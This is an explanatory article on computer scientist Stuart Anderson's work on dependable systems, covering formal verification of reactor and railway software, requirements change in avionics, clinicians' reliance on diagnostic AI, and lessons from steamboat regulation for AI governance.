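# Stuart Anderson on dependability and responsibility in autonomous and AI systems

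## Who is Stuart Anderson, and what makes a system dependable?

Stuart Anderson is a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh who studies how people can tell whether a computer system deserves the trust they place in it. He began with mathematical checks on nuclear and railway software, moved on to research in hospitals, and later studied medical AI and, with Bhargavi Ganesh and Shannon Vallor, AI governance.

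Anderson graduated in computer science from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh in 1974 and then studied there for a PhD, but did not submit a thesis because, as Anderson explains in *Curriculum Vitae*, a research post had brought new interests. Anderson became a lecturer at Heriot-Watt in 1979 and spent 1982–83 in Gothenburg with Bengt Nordström and Jan Smith's group, then the leading one in type theory, a branch of logic in which writing a program and proving it correct are a single activity. The University of Edinburgh appointed Anderson lecturer in 1986, senior lecturer in 1992 and professor of dependable systems in August 2011.

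Anderson probably no longer holds that chair. The University of Edinburgh's staff page *Stuart Anderson* (2025) still listed it in August 2025, but the university's *eSenate 28 January* (2026) includes a proposal for Senate to make Anderson Emeritus Professor of Dependable Systems. Senate confers such titles on professors who have just retired or are about to, according to the university's *Electronic Senate* (2025).

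Much of what follows about Anderson's career comes from a CV that Anderson wrote mostly around 2010. It reads like a case for promotion, and its assessments of impact are Anderson's own.

### Dependability, assurance and the safety case

Dependability is the degree to which people can justifiably trust a system to do its job. It covers safety, reliability, availability and security, which can conflict. In *A Case Study in Safety-Critical Design*, Anderson's Edinburgh colleague Glenn Bruns describes how, when a communication link fails in British Rail's computerised signalling, the equipment beside the track turns its signals to red and locks the points. Stopping the trains keeps them safe but makes that stretch of line unavailable. In other systems, availability can matter more. Finney (1998), in a thesis on formal methods, describes an information display for London's air traffic controllers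 that had to be running 99.97% of the time, which allows a little over two and a half hours of failure a year.

The important word in the definition is "justifiably". People often trust bad systems and distrust good ones, so trust alone is weak evidence that a system is dependable. Anderson's stated aim, in a University of Edinburgh profile, is systems that "evidently justify the trust we put in them".

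Assurance means using evidence and argument to give other people justified confidence in a system. For example, an engineer might show a regulator test results, a proof and a fault history. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Suffolk needed one for the software in its main reactor protection system. In a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard under *Sizewell B*, the minister Heathcoat-Amory said that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The burden of proof therefore lay with the company rather than the inspectors.

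A socio-technical system is a technical system together with the people, organisations and routines that make it work. In a hospital records system, for example, the database may run perfectly and the records still mislead if two wards use the same diagnostic code for different things.

Anderson divides the research into three strands: formal modelling, the study of how engineers represent and reason about designs, and the social embedding of systems.

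### Formal modelling

A formal model is a mathematical description of a system that is exact enough to prove statements about it. Anderson's best documented case concerns MSMIE (Multiprocessor Shared-Memory Information Exchange), a protocol that lets several processors pass data through shared memory. Westinghouse developed it, and the computer system that oversees the Sizewell B reactor uses it, as Klata and Bułak note in their slides on the protocol's rules, *Multiprocessor Shared-Memory Information Exchange*.

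In MSMIE, one processor writes data and others read it. Readers must never get a half-updated record, and any wait must be short and of fixed length. Holding a lock for the whole of each read or write would prevent half-updated records, but waits would no longer be short and of fixed length. MSMIE instead keeps three buffers, each labelled as being written, newest, being read, or idle, and processors hold the lock only while changing labels.

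When the writer finishes, its buffer becomes the newest, any buffer previously marked newest becomes idle, and the writer moves to an idle buffer. An arriving reader joins the buffer already being read, or takes the newest if none is being read. When the last reader leaves, the buffer becomes idle if there is a newer one, and otherwise becomes the newest again.

In *The Formalization and Analysis of a Communications Protocol*, Anderson and Bruns (1994) modelled these rules in CCS, the Calculus of Communicating Systems. CCS describes a system as processes that perform named actions. The term a.P stands for a process that does a and then behaves as P; P + Q can behave as either P or Q; P | Q runs P and Q side by side. They wrote the properties they wanted in the modal mu-calculus, a logic for stating what a process can or must do as it runs. For example, freedom from deadlock is written νZ.⟨−⟩tt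 ∧ [−]Z, which means that some action is possible now and that the same holds after any action. A program called the Concurrency Workbench did part of the checking.

Some properties hold. The writer, for example, can always proceed. What Anderson and Bruns found missing was a liveness property, meaning a guarantee that something desirable eventually happens. In Klata and Bułak's outline the desirable thing is that newly written values eventually get read, provided that readers keep coming and going. The rules allow this run:

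1. Reader 1 takes the newest buffer, A.
2. The writer finishes buffer B, which becomes the newest.
3. Reader 2 arrives, finds A being read, and joins it.
4. Reader 1 leaves. A stays in use because of Reader 2. Reader 1 returns and joins A again.
5. Reader 2 leaves and returns in the same way, and steps 4 and 5 repeat.

The writer keeps writing new values, but both readers keep reading the same old one. Nothing has crashed and no record is corrupt. A tester would see the problem only if they happened to produce this particular overlap and watched it for long enough.

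The repair in the slides adds a fourth buffer and a fifth label, "old". If a reader arrives while one buffer is being read and a newer one is waiting, the buffer in use becomes "old" and the reader takes the newer one. New readers cannot join an old buffer, so it empties as its current readers leave, and an endless relay of readers cannot keep it in use. Anderson and Bruns proved that their modified protocol has the missing property.

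There had been less danger than one might think from Anderson's CV, where he writes of analysing "failure in a key protocol". According to the published abstract, additional constraints already guarded against potential problems in actual operation. The work led to a protocol that no longer needed those constraints.

The railway work took a similar approach. British Rail's Solid State Interlocking is a computer system that sets signals and points, and stops signal operators from accidentally sending trains along routes that could lead to a collision or derailment. In *Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design*, Anderson's PhD student Matthew Morley (1996) modelled its "geographic data", the rules written for each track layout. He treated safety as an invariant, a statement that must be true in every state the system can reach. The direct model was too detailed to be of much general use, but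 Morley found a way to show that the rules preserve the invariant without searching every state, and he automated the argument in a theorem prover. A second model covered routes that cross from one interlocking computer's area into another's. It exposed "moderately serious design flaws", and Morley proved that a simple change removed them with negligible loss of performance.

A proof of this kind covers only the model and the formula, and somebody has to judge whether both are the right ones. Bruns, working alone on a cheaper, slower signalling link for remote stretches of line, wanted to show that the system would always detect a failure of the link. The obvious formula was true even of a process that does nothing, since a link that never fails never has an undetected failure, so Bruns had to add formulas requiring that failure be possible and that the clock be able to keep ticking. Bruns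 also conceded that CCS could express little about real time or probability, which matter a good deal on a railway.

### Diagrams that mislead

Many engineers draw diagrams when they design systems, while few use process calculus. Anderson worked with Keith Stenning, Corin Gurr and others at Edinburgh on formal theories of what a diagram helps its reader infer and where it can mislead them.

The main test case was the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs plant machinery. Engineers often program one by connecting boxes with lines. An international standard, IEC 1131-3, defines several graphical and textual languages for programming these controllers, and Anderson assessed it with another PhD student, Konstantinos Tourlas. Morley identified a basic weakness in the standard, which is that the relationship between its diagrams and its text language is entirely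 informal. An engineer may prove something about the text version of a program and have no guarantee that it holds for the diagram.

Anderson reports that errors the theory predicted have since arisen in practice and could cause accidents, though the CV gives no specific incident. Anderson also worked with a European group of industrial computing specialists to write guidance on using these controllers in safety systems, and describes the guidance as widely used. The same ideas were also applied to safety cases. A safety case can span many documents, and a diagram of its argument should make gaps easier to spot. Edinburgh's prototypes influenced ASCAD, a tool from the safety consultancy Adelard, and Anderson's main researcher in the area left to work at Adelard.

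### From components to organisations

The air traffic display offers some rare evidence on whether proving things about a design makes the finished system better. The software company Praxis built the display. Anderson worked with Praxis to analyse a recovery protocol in an air traffic information system, quite possibly this one. Praxis opened its records to outside researchers, and Finney reports that after delivery, modules with a formal design needed 0.58 changes per thousand lines of code, against 1.61 for the rest. But the critical modules, which got the formal design, also got the best developers, and Praxis had an unusually careful engineering culture. Finney concluded that there was no quantitative evidence that formal design alone yields better code.

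The factors that complicate this comparison are largely facts about people and how a firm organises them. Anderson came to a compatible view from practice. He still found modelling useful, but he thought the organisation around a system largely determines which possible failures get attention. Many failures also begin in communication between the specialists who build, install and run a system, with no single component at fault. People prevent failures as well as cause them. For example, a nurse who doubts an odd reading and takes it again can prevent an accident that no model of the software would include.

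Anderson adds that accidents rarely have a single cause. If that is right, proving one component correct removes one contributing cause, but the same accident may still happen in other ways. An engineer who wants to prevent it has to study the system's setting too.

Anderson did so with sociologists, among them Donald MacKenzie and Robin Williams. One project used ethnography, the close observation of people at work, to examine how NHS staff classify entries in patient information systems. Anderson writes that the project changed practice at the study site in Lothian. The evidence for this local change is his own account, which is harder for an outsider to check than the flaw in MSMIE. He acknowledges that work so tied to particular domains can be hard to publish in prominent venues, and attributes most of its impact to direct work with companies and to former students and researchers who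 moved into industry.

Another study, from 1992 to 1996, looked at how safety standards are written. This mattered in practice to anyone in formal methods because, as Morley notes, the Ministry of Defence's interim standard 00-55 made formal methods mandatory for projects it covered. The drafters of a standard could therefore turn an academic technique into a contractual duty. Adelard wrote 00-55, and Anderson credits the firm with applying the study's findings to writing standards.

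### The Dependability Interdisciplinary Research Collaboration

The largest project of this kind was the Dependability Interdisciplinary Research Collaboration, or DIRC, which ran from July 2000 to June 2006. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, gave it £7,331,719. The universities of City, Edinburgh, Lancaster, Newcastle and York took part. Anderson led the Edinburgh side, whose share was £1.5 million. He reports that DIRC was one of five collaborations chosen from more than 120 proposals and that its final review rated it internationally leading.

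According to the University of York's *DIRC*, the case for the project was that computer hardware and software had become far more dependable, while the wider systems of computers, people and organisations still often failed disastrously. The collaborators therefore studied these wider systems. The Centre for Software Reliability's *DIRC*, a summary from the City team, defines a "computer-based system" as including its human users and the social context of its use. On that definition, a hospital cannot buy a dependable system off the shelf, because the hospital's staff and the setting they work in are part of the system.

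Each site brought its own expertise. York worked on timing. Sommerville recalls in *Research* that he led the work on socio-technical influences at Lancaster, much of it social analysis of workplaces where dependability mattered. The University of Edinburgh's *Interdisciplinary Research Collaboration on Dependability* lists MacKenzie, Williams and Luciana D'Adderio among Edinburgh's researchers. MacKenzie studied the stability of financial markets. Anderson started or joined studies of breast screening, neonatal intensive care and patient records under DIRC and related projects.

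DIRC also changed what a safety case might look like. Its members worked with a broader idea, the dependability case, which includes all the evidence and reasoning used to assess a system. They proposed that each claim in it should carry a degree of confidence. Someone who claimed that "this system will fail less than once in ten thousand hours" would also have to state how sure anyone can be of that, and why.

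A follow-on project, INDEED, took this further from 2006, with £393,000 for Anderson's part. The University of York's *INDEED* describes a plan to find out why people trust a case more or less than its contents warrant. It also lists poorly allocated responsibility as an important cause of failure in its own right, alongside misplaced trust in a system's parts. The project was meant to give designers ways to model who is responsible for what before a system goes into use. Meanwhile, Anderson and the Edinburgh researcher Massimo Felici were writing up the DIRC work on risk in a book.

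## How can a system be shown to be safe when it keeps changing?

A safety case covers one version of a system, used for one purpose in one setting. It may no longer describe the system after the developer changes the software. Even if the software stays the same, the safety case may be wrong about the risk when the use changes, for example when a hospital starts using the software on different patients. AI that learns from data raises both problems, because developers retrain their models and a model's accuracy depends on how closely new cases resemble the data it learned from.

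Anderson first studied the problem in conventional aircraft software, which changes only when engineers change it.

### Counting changes in aircraft software

Requirements evolution is change over time in what people require a system to do. Anderson and Felici (2000), in *Controlling Requirements Evolution*, studied it in a safety-critical avionics system. The supplier was writing the software to the most stringent level of DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software. Its log of requirements changes covered eight functions and 22 releases. The fullest account of the data is in Felici (2004), *Observational Models of Requirements Evolution*, the thesis Massimo Felici wrote as Anderson's PhD student.

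Changes were expensive. A change to certified software meant repeating the entire verification, and a change to the requirements meant going through the whole development process again. A manager would therefore want to know whether the requirements had settled down before seeking certification. Felici started with a maturity index adapted from an IEEE standard, and then used two refinements that he and Anderson had proposed:

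- **Requirements Maturity Index** = (R − C) / R, where R is the number of requirements in the current release and C is the number added, deleted or modified in that release.
- **Requirements Stability Index** = (R − T) / R, where T is the number of changes since the first release.
- **Historical Requirements Maturity Index** = (R − T/n) / R, where n is the number of releases so far.

As an invented example, suppose the tenth release has 400 requirements, with 40 changes in that release and 300 since the start. The maturity index is 0.90, the stability index is 0.25 and the historical index is 0.925. If nothing changes in the eleventh release, the maturity index rises to its maximum of 1, while the stability index stays at 0.25 and the historical index rises only to 0.93. A manager who looked only at the maturity index would think the requirements were finished after a single release without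 changes.

In the real project the specification kept growing. As people came to understand the system better, they split vague requirements into precise ones and noticed others they had left out. Testing revealed more. The stability index fell in roughly a straight line over the 22 releases. The historical index dipped at each major release and recovered over the next few.

Some functions changed much more than others, which the totals don't show. The function that described the hardware architecture changed very little, and only in one early release. By the last release, two other functions had been through more changes than they had requirements. Functions that changed a lot early on tended to change less later, and those that changed little early on tended to change more later. This is a problem for anyone hoping to certify the stable parts first, because a function that looks settled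 halfway through may soon start changing.

Felici also asked which functions depended on one another. When engineers found a fault they filed an anomaly report, and a single report sometimes led to changes in two functions. Felici used the number of these shared reports as a measure of dependency. One pair of functions shared five. A table of such counts would help someone maintaining a safety case identify which other parts of the argument may need rechecking when one part changes. The table wouldn't show when changes were made, though, and engineers may put two linked changes into different releases.

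All this evidence comes from one project at one supplier, and Felici acknowledges that the counts depend partly on working practices. If company policy is to delete a requirement and write a new one instead of editing it, each revision counts as two changes. The supplier's log also included rewordings made only for clarity, and the indexes give these the same weight as a change to a safety limit. Anderson and Felici had already reported problems with using such metrics to control requirements. They suggested managing requirements across a whole product line, and Felici's results show one advantage of doing so, since a company could reuse the stable parts in its next system.

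The indexes would also miss much of what worries people about machine learning. A developer can retrain a diagnostic model on new scans without changing the requirement that it detect 90% of fractures. The maturity index would then be 1 even though the model's behaviour had changed. The dependency table applies better to machine learning, since a developer can record for any system which faults led to changes in which parts.

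The avionics log covers development, when engineers expect change, but requirements also change after a system enters service. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, studied seven spacecraft and the changes to onboard software requirements that followed critical anomalies after launch. Each change would have required revising a safety case that was complete at launch.

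### Risk that crosses organisations

Felici's second case was a company that made smart cards, such as bank cards and phone cards. He interviewed staff using a 152-question questionnaire and read the company's change records. The data were sparse, but they showed that people in one company can see the same change differently. Project managers wanted to see more of what the engineers were building, while many engineers disliked any control over their work. Those responsible for the process wanted better measures of change, and those working on the product wanted to know which software functions they could reuse. Felici found that even a single change affected many technical and social parts of the business.

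In *Emerging Technological Risk* (2012), Anderson and Felici widened the focus from one company to technological innovation in general. In a classical risk analysis, analysts list the hazards and estimate how likely and how harmful each is. Anderson and Felici wanted to extend this approach to hazards that arise between a technology and the people around it, and used case studies to identify three classes of such hazards.

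One class concerns risk that crosses organisational boundaries. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic tool from a company that trained it on another hospital's scans and runs it on another company's servers. Each organisation could analyse its own hazards carefully and still miss one that depends on all four organisations.

Anderson's work also concerns how technologies develop as people resolve tensions between an organisation and its tools. Suppose nurses complain that an alarm goes off too often, and the supplier makes it less sensitive. The ward is quieter, but the nurses now need another way to spot the patients the alarm misses, so solving one problem has changed both the system and its risks.

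The remaining class concerns social behaviour, which shapes technology and is shaped by it. Anderson and Felici's chapter titles follow roughly the same order: "Unbounded Technology", "Technological Evolution", and then "Social Connectivity" and "Hardening Social Links".

If Anderson and Felici are right, nobody can complete a hazard analysis before launch, because some hazards do not exist until people start using the technology. Innovators would have to keep looking for hazards, both inside and outside their own organisation, for as long as the system is in use. This is plausible but hard to turn into an engineering procedure. Piotr Cholda, who reviewed the book for *Computing Reviews* in July 2012, wrote that it presents the problem "at a very high level" and discusses it thoroughly but qualitatively. An engineer could use the three classes as prompts when searching for hazards, but would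 need other methods to estimate how likely each hazard is.

### How clinicians learn when to trust AI

Anderson watched people adjust to new technology in hospitals. When the Scottish breast screening programme was moving to digital mammography, Anderson worked on a training tool for its mammographers, based on detailed observation of their work. The programme had to replace its equipment, and the staff also had to learn to work with the new images.

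Diagnostic AI requires a similar adjustment. Robin Williams, Anderson, Kathrin Cresswell and colleagues studied it in *Domesticating AI in medical diagnosis* (*Technology in Society*, 2024). "Domestication" is the process by which users fit a new technology into their work and learn when to rely on it. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation, a research project led from Edinburgh, supported the work.

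The researchers compared four case studies from different points in a tool's life. In the two early-stage cases, people were trying to show that an AI tool could be useful in practice at all. In the two later cases, hospitals were rolling out more established tools and using them more widely. This let the researchers compare the questions people ask before adopting a tool with those they ask afterwards.

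People first ran experiments to find out what a tool might do for patients. Later they tried to verify that it was dependable in real clinics while extending it to more places and tasks. These aims are in tension because evidence from one site may not apply to the next. Nobody coordinated the learning, and Williams, Anderson and their colleagues describe it as a social process in which different groups worked things out as they went along.

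Health professionals judged how well each tool performed and relied on it only where they had good reason to trust its results. The researchers call this a "de facto model of responsible use". For example, a radiologist might rely on a tool for obvious fractures and ignore it for subtle ones.

Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The 'Wild West' of Medicine*, note that regulators currently approve only "static" AI systems, which do not keep learning. Reassessing a retrained model also takes money and paperwork, so developers usually leave a model unchanged after deployment. Scanners, patients and medical practice still change, and clinicians compensate by deciding when to rely on the software and when to ignore it.

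That makes the clinicians' judgement part of the safety argument, although people writing a safety case before deployment cannot know where clinicians will end up trusting the tool. A hospital could add the limits of that trust to the safety case as staff discover them. Otherwise only the staff on duty know them, and a new doctor has to learn them again.

Williams, Anderson and their colleagues also saw hospitals moving from single tools to platforms that offer several. The cost of buying, installing and evaluating each tool separately had made stand-alone products hard to sustain, and a platform spreads some of that cost. A platform probably also makes tools easier to add or swap. A hospital that took months to assess its first tool might then switch on a sixth in an afternoon, even though the sixth needs its own evidence.

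Because so much changes after installation, the researchers want long studies across many sites, which they call "biographical". A short study of one hospital cannot show how a tool's performance varies between places or over time. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* offers independent support for their call for long studies. It reviewed 44 studies and sorted 2,540 pieces of data using an established framework for technology adoption, and none fell under the heading "embedding and adaptation over time".

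Four cases can show that selective reliance happens, but not how often clinicians are right about when to rely on the system, which matters most for safety.

### The same test in two clinics

A change of setting can undermine a safety case, as in this example, which is not Anderson's. A test detects 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of people without it (its specificity). Two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients.

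| | Clinic where 10% have the disease | Clinic where 1% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct positive results | 90 | 9 |
| False positive results | 90 | 99 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 50% | about 8% |
| Cases the test misses | 10 | 1 |

If p is the share of patients who have the disease, the share of positive results that are right is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)). The test is just as accurate in the second clinic, but a larger share of its positive results are wrong because many more of the patients there are healthy.

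Suppose the safety case claims that doctors can reasonably send everyone with a positive result for a biopsy. The evidence is a trial that measured the 90% figures. The claim also depends on an assumption, perhaps one that nobody wrote down, that about one patient in ten has the disease. In the second clinic, the software is identical and the evidence may still be good, but the assumption is false, so the claim no longer follows. Of the 108 people whom doctors send for a biopsy there, 99 are healthy. An engineer who reviews the case only when the software changes would have no reason to look at it again.

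One response is to adjust the tool. At the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 99.1% for half of its positive results at the second clinic to be correct. Staff or suppliers can raise the decision threshold on most tools to reduce false alarms, but the tool then misses more disease. Zając and colleagues (2024), in *It depends*, worked through such choices in 19 design sessions with 13 radiologists from seven clinical sites in Denmark and Kenya. They concluded that designers need to configure a tool for the place where people will use it, including its decision threshold, functions and medical focus.

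Clinicians would probably notice the problem in the second clinic, because eleven out of twelve alarms would be false. They would soon stop trusting the alarms, and this selective reliance would act as a crude safety check. Moving the tool from the second clinic to the first is more dangerous. Its alarms become more reliable, but missed cases rise from one to ten per thousand patients. Staff discover false alarms when they follow them up, but they may not learn about a missed case for months, if at all.

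### When clinicians cannot choose well

To rely on a tool selectively, clinicians need information about where it fails and time to check its output. Interviews by Ganesh and colleagues suggest that many hospitals provide neither. Between March 2024 and March 2025, they interviewed 22 people in the US and UK, mostly radiologists, radiation oncologists and researchers. Most of the interviewees had helped to govern AI in a hospital or professional society.

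The interviewees commonly worried about over-reliance, poor performance on local patients, and performance that drifts over time. One American radiologist described AI arriving so gradually that a department finds it has five tools and is not really tracking the quality of any of them. Another, at a hospital short of resources, trusted vendors to report how well their own products worked. A British clinical scientist told of a radiologist whose hospital had already deployed some AI tools. The radiologist had assumed that a CE mark, which a product needs for sale in the EU, meant a tool would work on the hospital's own data.

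Some hospitals do better by first running a new tool in "shadow mode", in the background, while staff measure its performance, and then releasing it to a small group. But several interviewees said that manufacturers were reluctant to allow trial periods. A British radiologist said that procurement rules offered no real way to test a tool on local data, so staff had to score the vendor's evidence instead. A British radiation oncologist said that surveillance after launch becomes "an afterthought" because getting approval has already taken so much work.

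The stated use can also be wrong from the start. Ganesh and colleagues cite research suggesting that slow approvals encourage companies to apply for a lower-risk category while assuming that clinicians will use the product for something else. A safety case for the approved use would then provide little evidence about the product's safety in actual use on the wards.

One story from the interviews shows how expert judgement can fail to settle whether an AI result is right. An AI tool reported a brain haemorrhage, but a radiologist looked at the scan and said there was none. The treating doctor, who had also seen the AI result, insisted that the radiologist ring a specialist at another hospital in the middle of the night to confirm. The radiologist had relied on the tool selectively, as Williams, Anderson and their colleagues describe, but its result had also reached someone less able to judge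 it.

These interviews show that people who work with the tools see over-reliance as a problem, but not how common it is. Nearly all the American interviewees worked at academic medical centres, and Ganesh and colleagues had little access to poorly resourced hospitals, where checking is likely to be weaker.

Time pressure can erode good habits even when staff know the risks. *No longer morally justifiable*, an anthropological study of AI in healthcare, describes caregivers who adopted riskier practices with the technology because they had come to see making patients wait a long time as unacceptable. Managers may also expect staff to work faster once a time-saving tool arrives, so staff may not have more time to check its output.

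The problem may still be at an early stage. In *Towards Clinically Useful AI*, Zając, Andersen and colleagues (2025) found from fieldwork at nine sites in Denmark and Kenya that real-world use of AI in radiology remained low. As use grows, hospitals will have more tools to monitor, and much of the governance work that Ganesh and colleagues heard about already depends on volunteers.

### Testing in stages

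Current advice on medical AI tries to deal with these problems by testing a tool several times in increasingly realistic conditions. One review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, sets out such a sequence:

1. Developers measure the tool's performance on their own data.
2. Independent teams test it on outside data, and then on new patients as they arrive.
3. Researchers study how clinicians work with it and how it fits into their routine.
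4. They compare what happens to patients with and without it.
5. Surveillance continues after deployment.

The review also asks developers to state the intended population, the operating threshold and the consequences of each kind of error. Stating the population would expose the hidden assumption in the two-clinic example, since a test intended for patients with a 10% risk would need new evidence before a clinic used it for mass screening. The review warns that high accuracy on past data is not enough if a tool fails when the disease's prevalence or the mix of cases changes.

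This is a large improvement on a safety case for a fixed product, and it fits the call by Williams, Anderson and their colleagues to follow tools over time. Anderson's work also offers some guidance on what to do once surveillance finds a change. Felici's dependency counts give a reason to keep a record of which faults affected which parts of a system, so that a hospital that updates one tool on a platform knows what else to recheck. The research on domestication gives a reason to record when staff override a tool or stop using it, because their behaviour may reveal a problem before the accuracy figures do.

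Anderson's methods are less useful for analysing the inside of a learning system. His formal work on MSMIE was possible because engineers had written down the protocol's rules, and he could check every run those rules allowed. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers, with no comparable list of rules to check. His studies with Felici and Williams also give no threshold for how much a model, its patients or its users can change before the old safety case is no longer good enough. A hospital that finds its tool's sensitivity has slipped from 90% to 87% would still have to decide whether to carry on, retest or switch it off.

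## What do steamboat accidents say about responsibility for AI?

When a hospital's diagnostic tool misses a tumour, the patient may want to know who is responsible. People usually hold someone morally responsible for a harm if that person was able to know what they were doing and had competent control over it. They would usually hold a driver responsible for a crash caused by speeding past a school, but not for one caused by brakes that failed without warning a day after a mechanic passed them.

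An autonomous system makes decisions or acts without a person directing each step. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when such a system also learns, there may be nobody who meets the two conditions. In *Find the Gap* (2024), the Edinburgh philosophers Vallor and Vierkant explain the argument by comparing learning systems with older machines. A mechanical loom also runs by itself, but its makers can predict what it will do. If it injures someone in normal use, the blame falls on whoever should have foreseen or prevented the injury. Nobody can fully predict what a learning system will do in a particular case, even when it is working as designed. When it causes harm, its makers could not have foreseen the error and its operator was not controlling it, so it seems unfair to blame either. Blaming the machine is pointless because it understands nothing of what it did. The result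 is a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and nobody seems properly responsible.

Someone who chooses to use a machine they know to be unpredictable is not necessarily to blame for its errors. If a tool missed five cancers in every hundred where radiologists missed ten, a hospital would be right to use it, but five patients would still suffer from errors that nobody could have foreseen. Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* cites Christian List's proposal that an AI system might itself bear responsibility, much as an organisation can.

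Most of the hospital staff whom Ganesh and colleagues interviewed about AI in radiology saw no gap in responsibility for individual cases. Nearly all thought the clinician using the tool was responsible for what happened to the patient, and usually meant whoever had signed the report or acted on it. They were less sure what would happen if the AI worked more autonomously, and they disagreed about who should check a tool's performance over time. One British clinical scientist saw little point in planning the monitoring "until someone agrees whose responsibility it is".

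A hospital can therefore leave a clinician to take the blame for a system they barely control, while giving nobody the job of noticing that the system is getting worse. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the clinician's position a "moral crumple zone".

### The steamboat paper

From 2021, Anderson and Vallor supervised Bhargavi Ganesh's doctoral research at Edinburgh on how governance might close such gaps. According to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Who's Responsible Anyway?*, Ganesh studied governance by regulators, organisations and professions, and treated it as a kind of innovation that people design, test and revise. The research also informed Edinburgh's project on governing autonomous systems.

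Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor's paper on steamboat accidents and AI, *If It Ain't Broke Don't Fix It*, won a best paper award at We Robot 2022, a conference on robot law and policy at the University of Washington. The account of their argument below relies on a summary, the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *CTMF PhD student receives Best Paper award at We Robot 2022 conference*, not on the paper's full text.

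Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor think governments already have many of the tools they need to govern AI, provided that they coordinate them. They argue against the idea that AI is so new and complex that only unprecedented measures could govern it. Steamboats were also new and dangerous, and the US government responded constructively with few resources.

Their central claim is that regulation takes trial and error. A technology and people's use of it change together, so the rules have to keep changing too, whereas sceptics tend to picture a single law that has to be right when it is passed. Anderson and Felici found a similar process in aircraft software, where engineers learned what the system had to do partly by building and testing it.

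They also conclude from the steamboats that AI needs independent government auditors and, more tentatively, that licensing could be useful. They warn that new forms of governance must not create perverse market incentives or worsen existing imbalances of power. Ganesh (2024) gives reasons to insist on independence in *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem*, a report written without Anderson or Vallor. Ganesh cites Enron's accounting scandal and the US aviation regulator's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX as cases where the checkers were too close to the companies they checked.

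The 2022 paper also treats differences between national rules as an opportunity. American efforts inspired Britain to pass comprehensive steamboat regulation, while the US borrowed engineering standards, and penalties for steamboat inspectors, from Britain and France. On this view, countries can copy what works elsewhere rather than fight over whose approach to AI will win.

### From explosions to laws

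The Centre's summary does not name particular American laws, but three economists, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe how Congress came to pass them:

- **1824:** The *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A bill for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers died in the House.
- **1830:** The *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst, in what historians consider the first federal research grant.
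- **1832:** A bill that would have required federally funded inspections failed.
- **1838:** The Senate passed a bill early in the year. In April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151, and the House then acted. The result was the first federal safety regulation, with an inspection system that Langlois and colleagues call "rather toothless".
- **1852:** Congress passed a stronger act.

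According to a post on a mariners' forum, *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852*, the 1838 act concentrated on criminal negligence by captains and operators, while the 1852 act concentrated on technical matters, including boiler inspections and licensing. Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor have in mind this pattern of a weak law followed by a better one.

### Did the laws make steamboats safer?

In an earlier history of these laws, John G. Burke presented the unregulated system as failing until enlightened regulation replaced it. Langlois and colleagues tested this account using new estimates of explosions, deaths and distance travelled on the western rivers. The table shows the averages of their yearly rates for three periods. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

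| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 3.4 | 29 |
| 1839–1852 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1853–1860 | 0.2 | 3 |

The first act may not have caused the big fall in explosions after 1838. Explosions per mile had already roughly halved between the late 1820s and the years just before the act. In their statistical analysis, Langlois and colleagues found that the 1852 act sharply reduced explosions at first, but they found no comparable effect from the 1838 act. By 1852, the industry had already been getting safer for decades.

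Much of the improvement came from better equipment. Most boiler explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The fire kept burning, the water level fell, and the exposed metal weakened. The "doctor pump", which spread in the years before 1852, kept feeding the boiler while the boat was docked. Owners also adopted stronger boiler heads and better gauges.

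Government contributed knowledge as well as rules. Between 1831 and 1836 the Franklin Institute's team ran experiments that included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded, and showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. But few people on the rivers knew of the team's report, which had a separate print run of only 500 copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from it. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation did.

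If they are right, the history supports inspectors and licences less strongly than the 2022 paper's argument requires, though it still supports a broader role for government. Ganesh's 2024 report uses the historian Peter Maust's classification of government responses to steamboat accidents, which includes collecting information and testing inventions as well as legal penalties and comprehensive regulation. The Franklin Institute's work belongs on that list. Research and regulation also worked together. The 1852 act required steam gauges, and inventors took out some 30 patents for them between 1850 and 1860, after almost none before.

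The study is a first draft, and its figures leave out fires, collisions with sunken trees and other accidents. The statistics also cannot easily show whether owners made boats safer partly because they feared a stricter law.

Steamboat accidents show why the public and an economist could see the same industry so differently. Deaths per mile in 1852 were about a fifth of what they had been in 1825, but people travelled about 40 times as far. Multiplying the rates by the distances gives about 30 deaths in 1825 and nearly 240 in 1852. Similarly, an AI tool's error rate could fall every year while the number of people it harmed kept rising.

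A regulator would need both figures, and for AI it would often have neither. Ganesh's report recommends a single public body to record harms from AI across all sectors. That would help count harms, but to calculate a rate, it would also need to know how often people use each system. For steamboats, historians had to reconstruct the mileage more than a century later.

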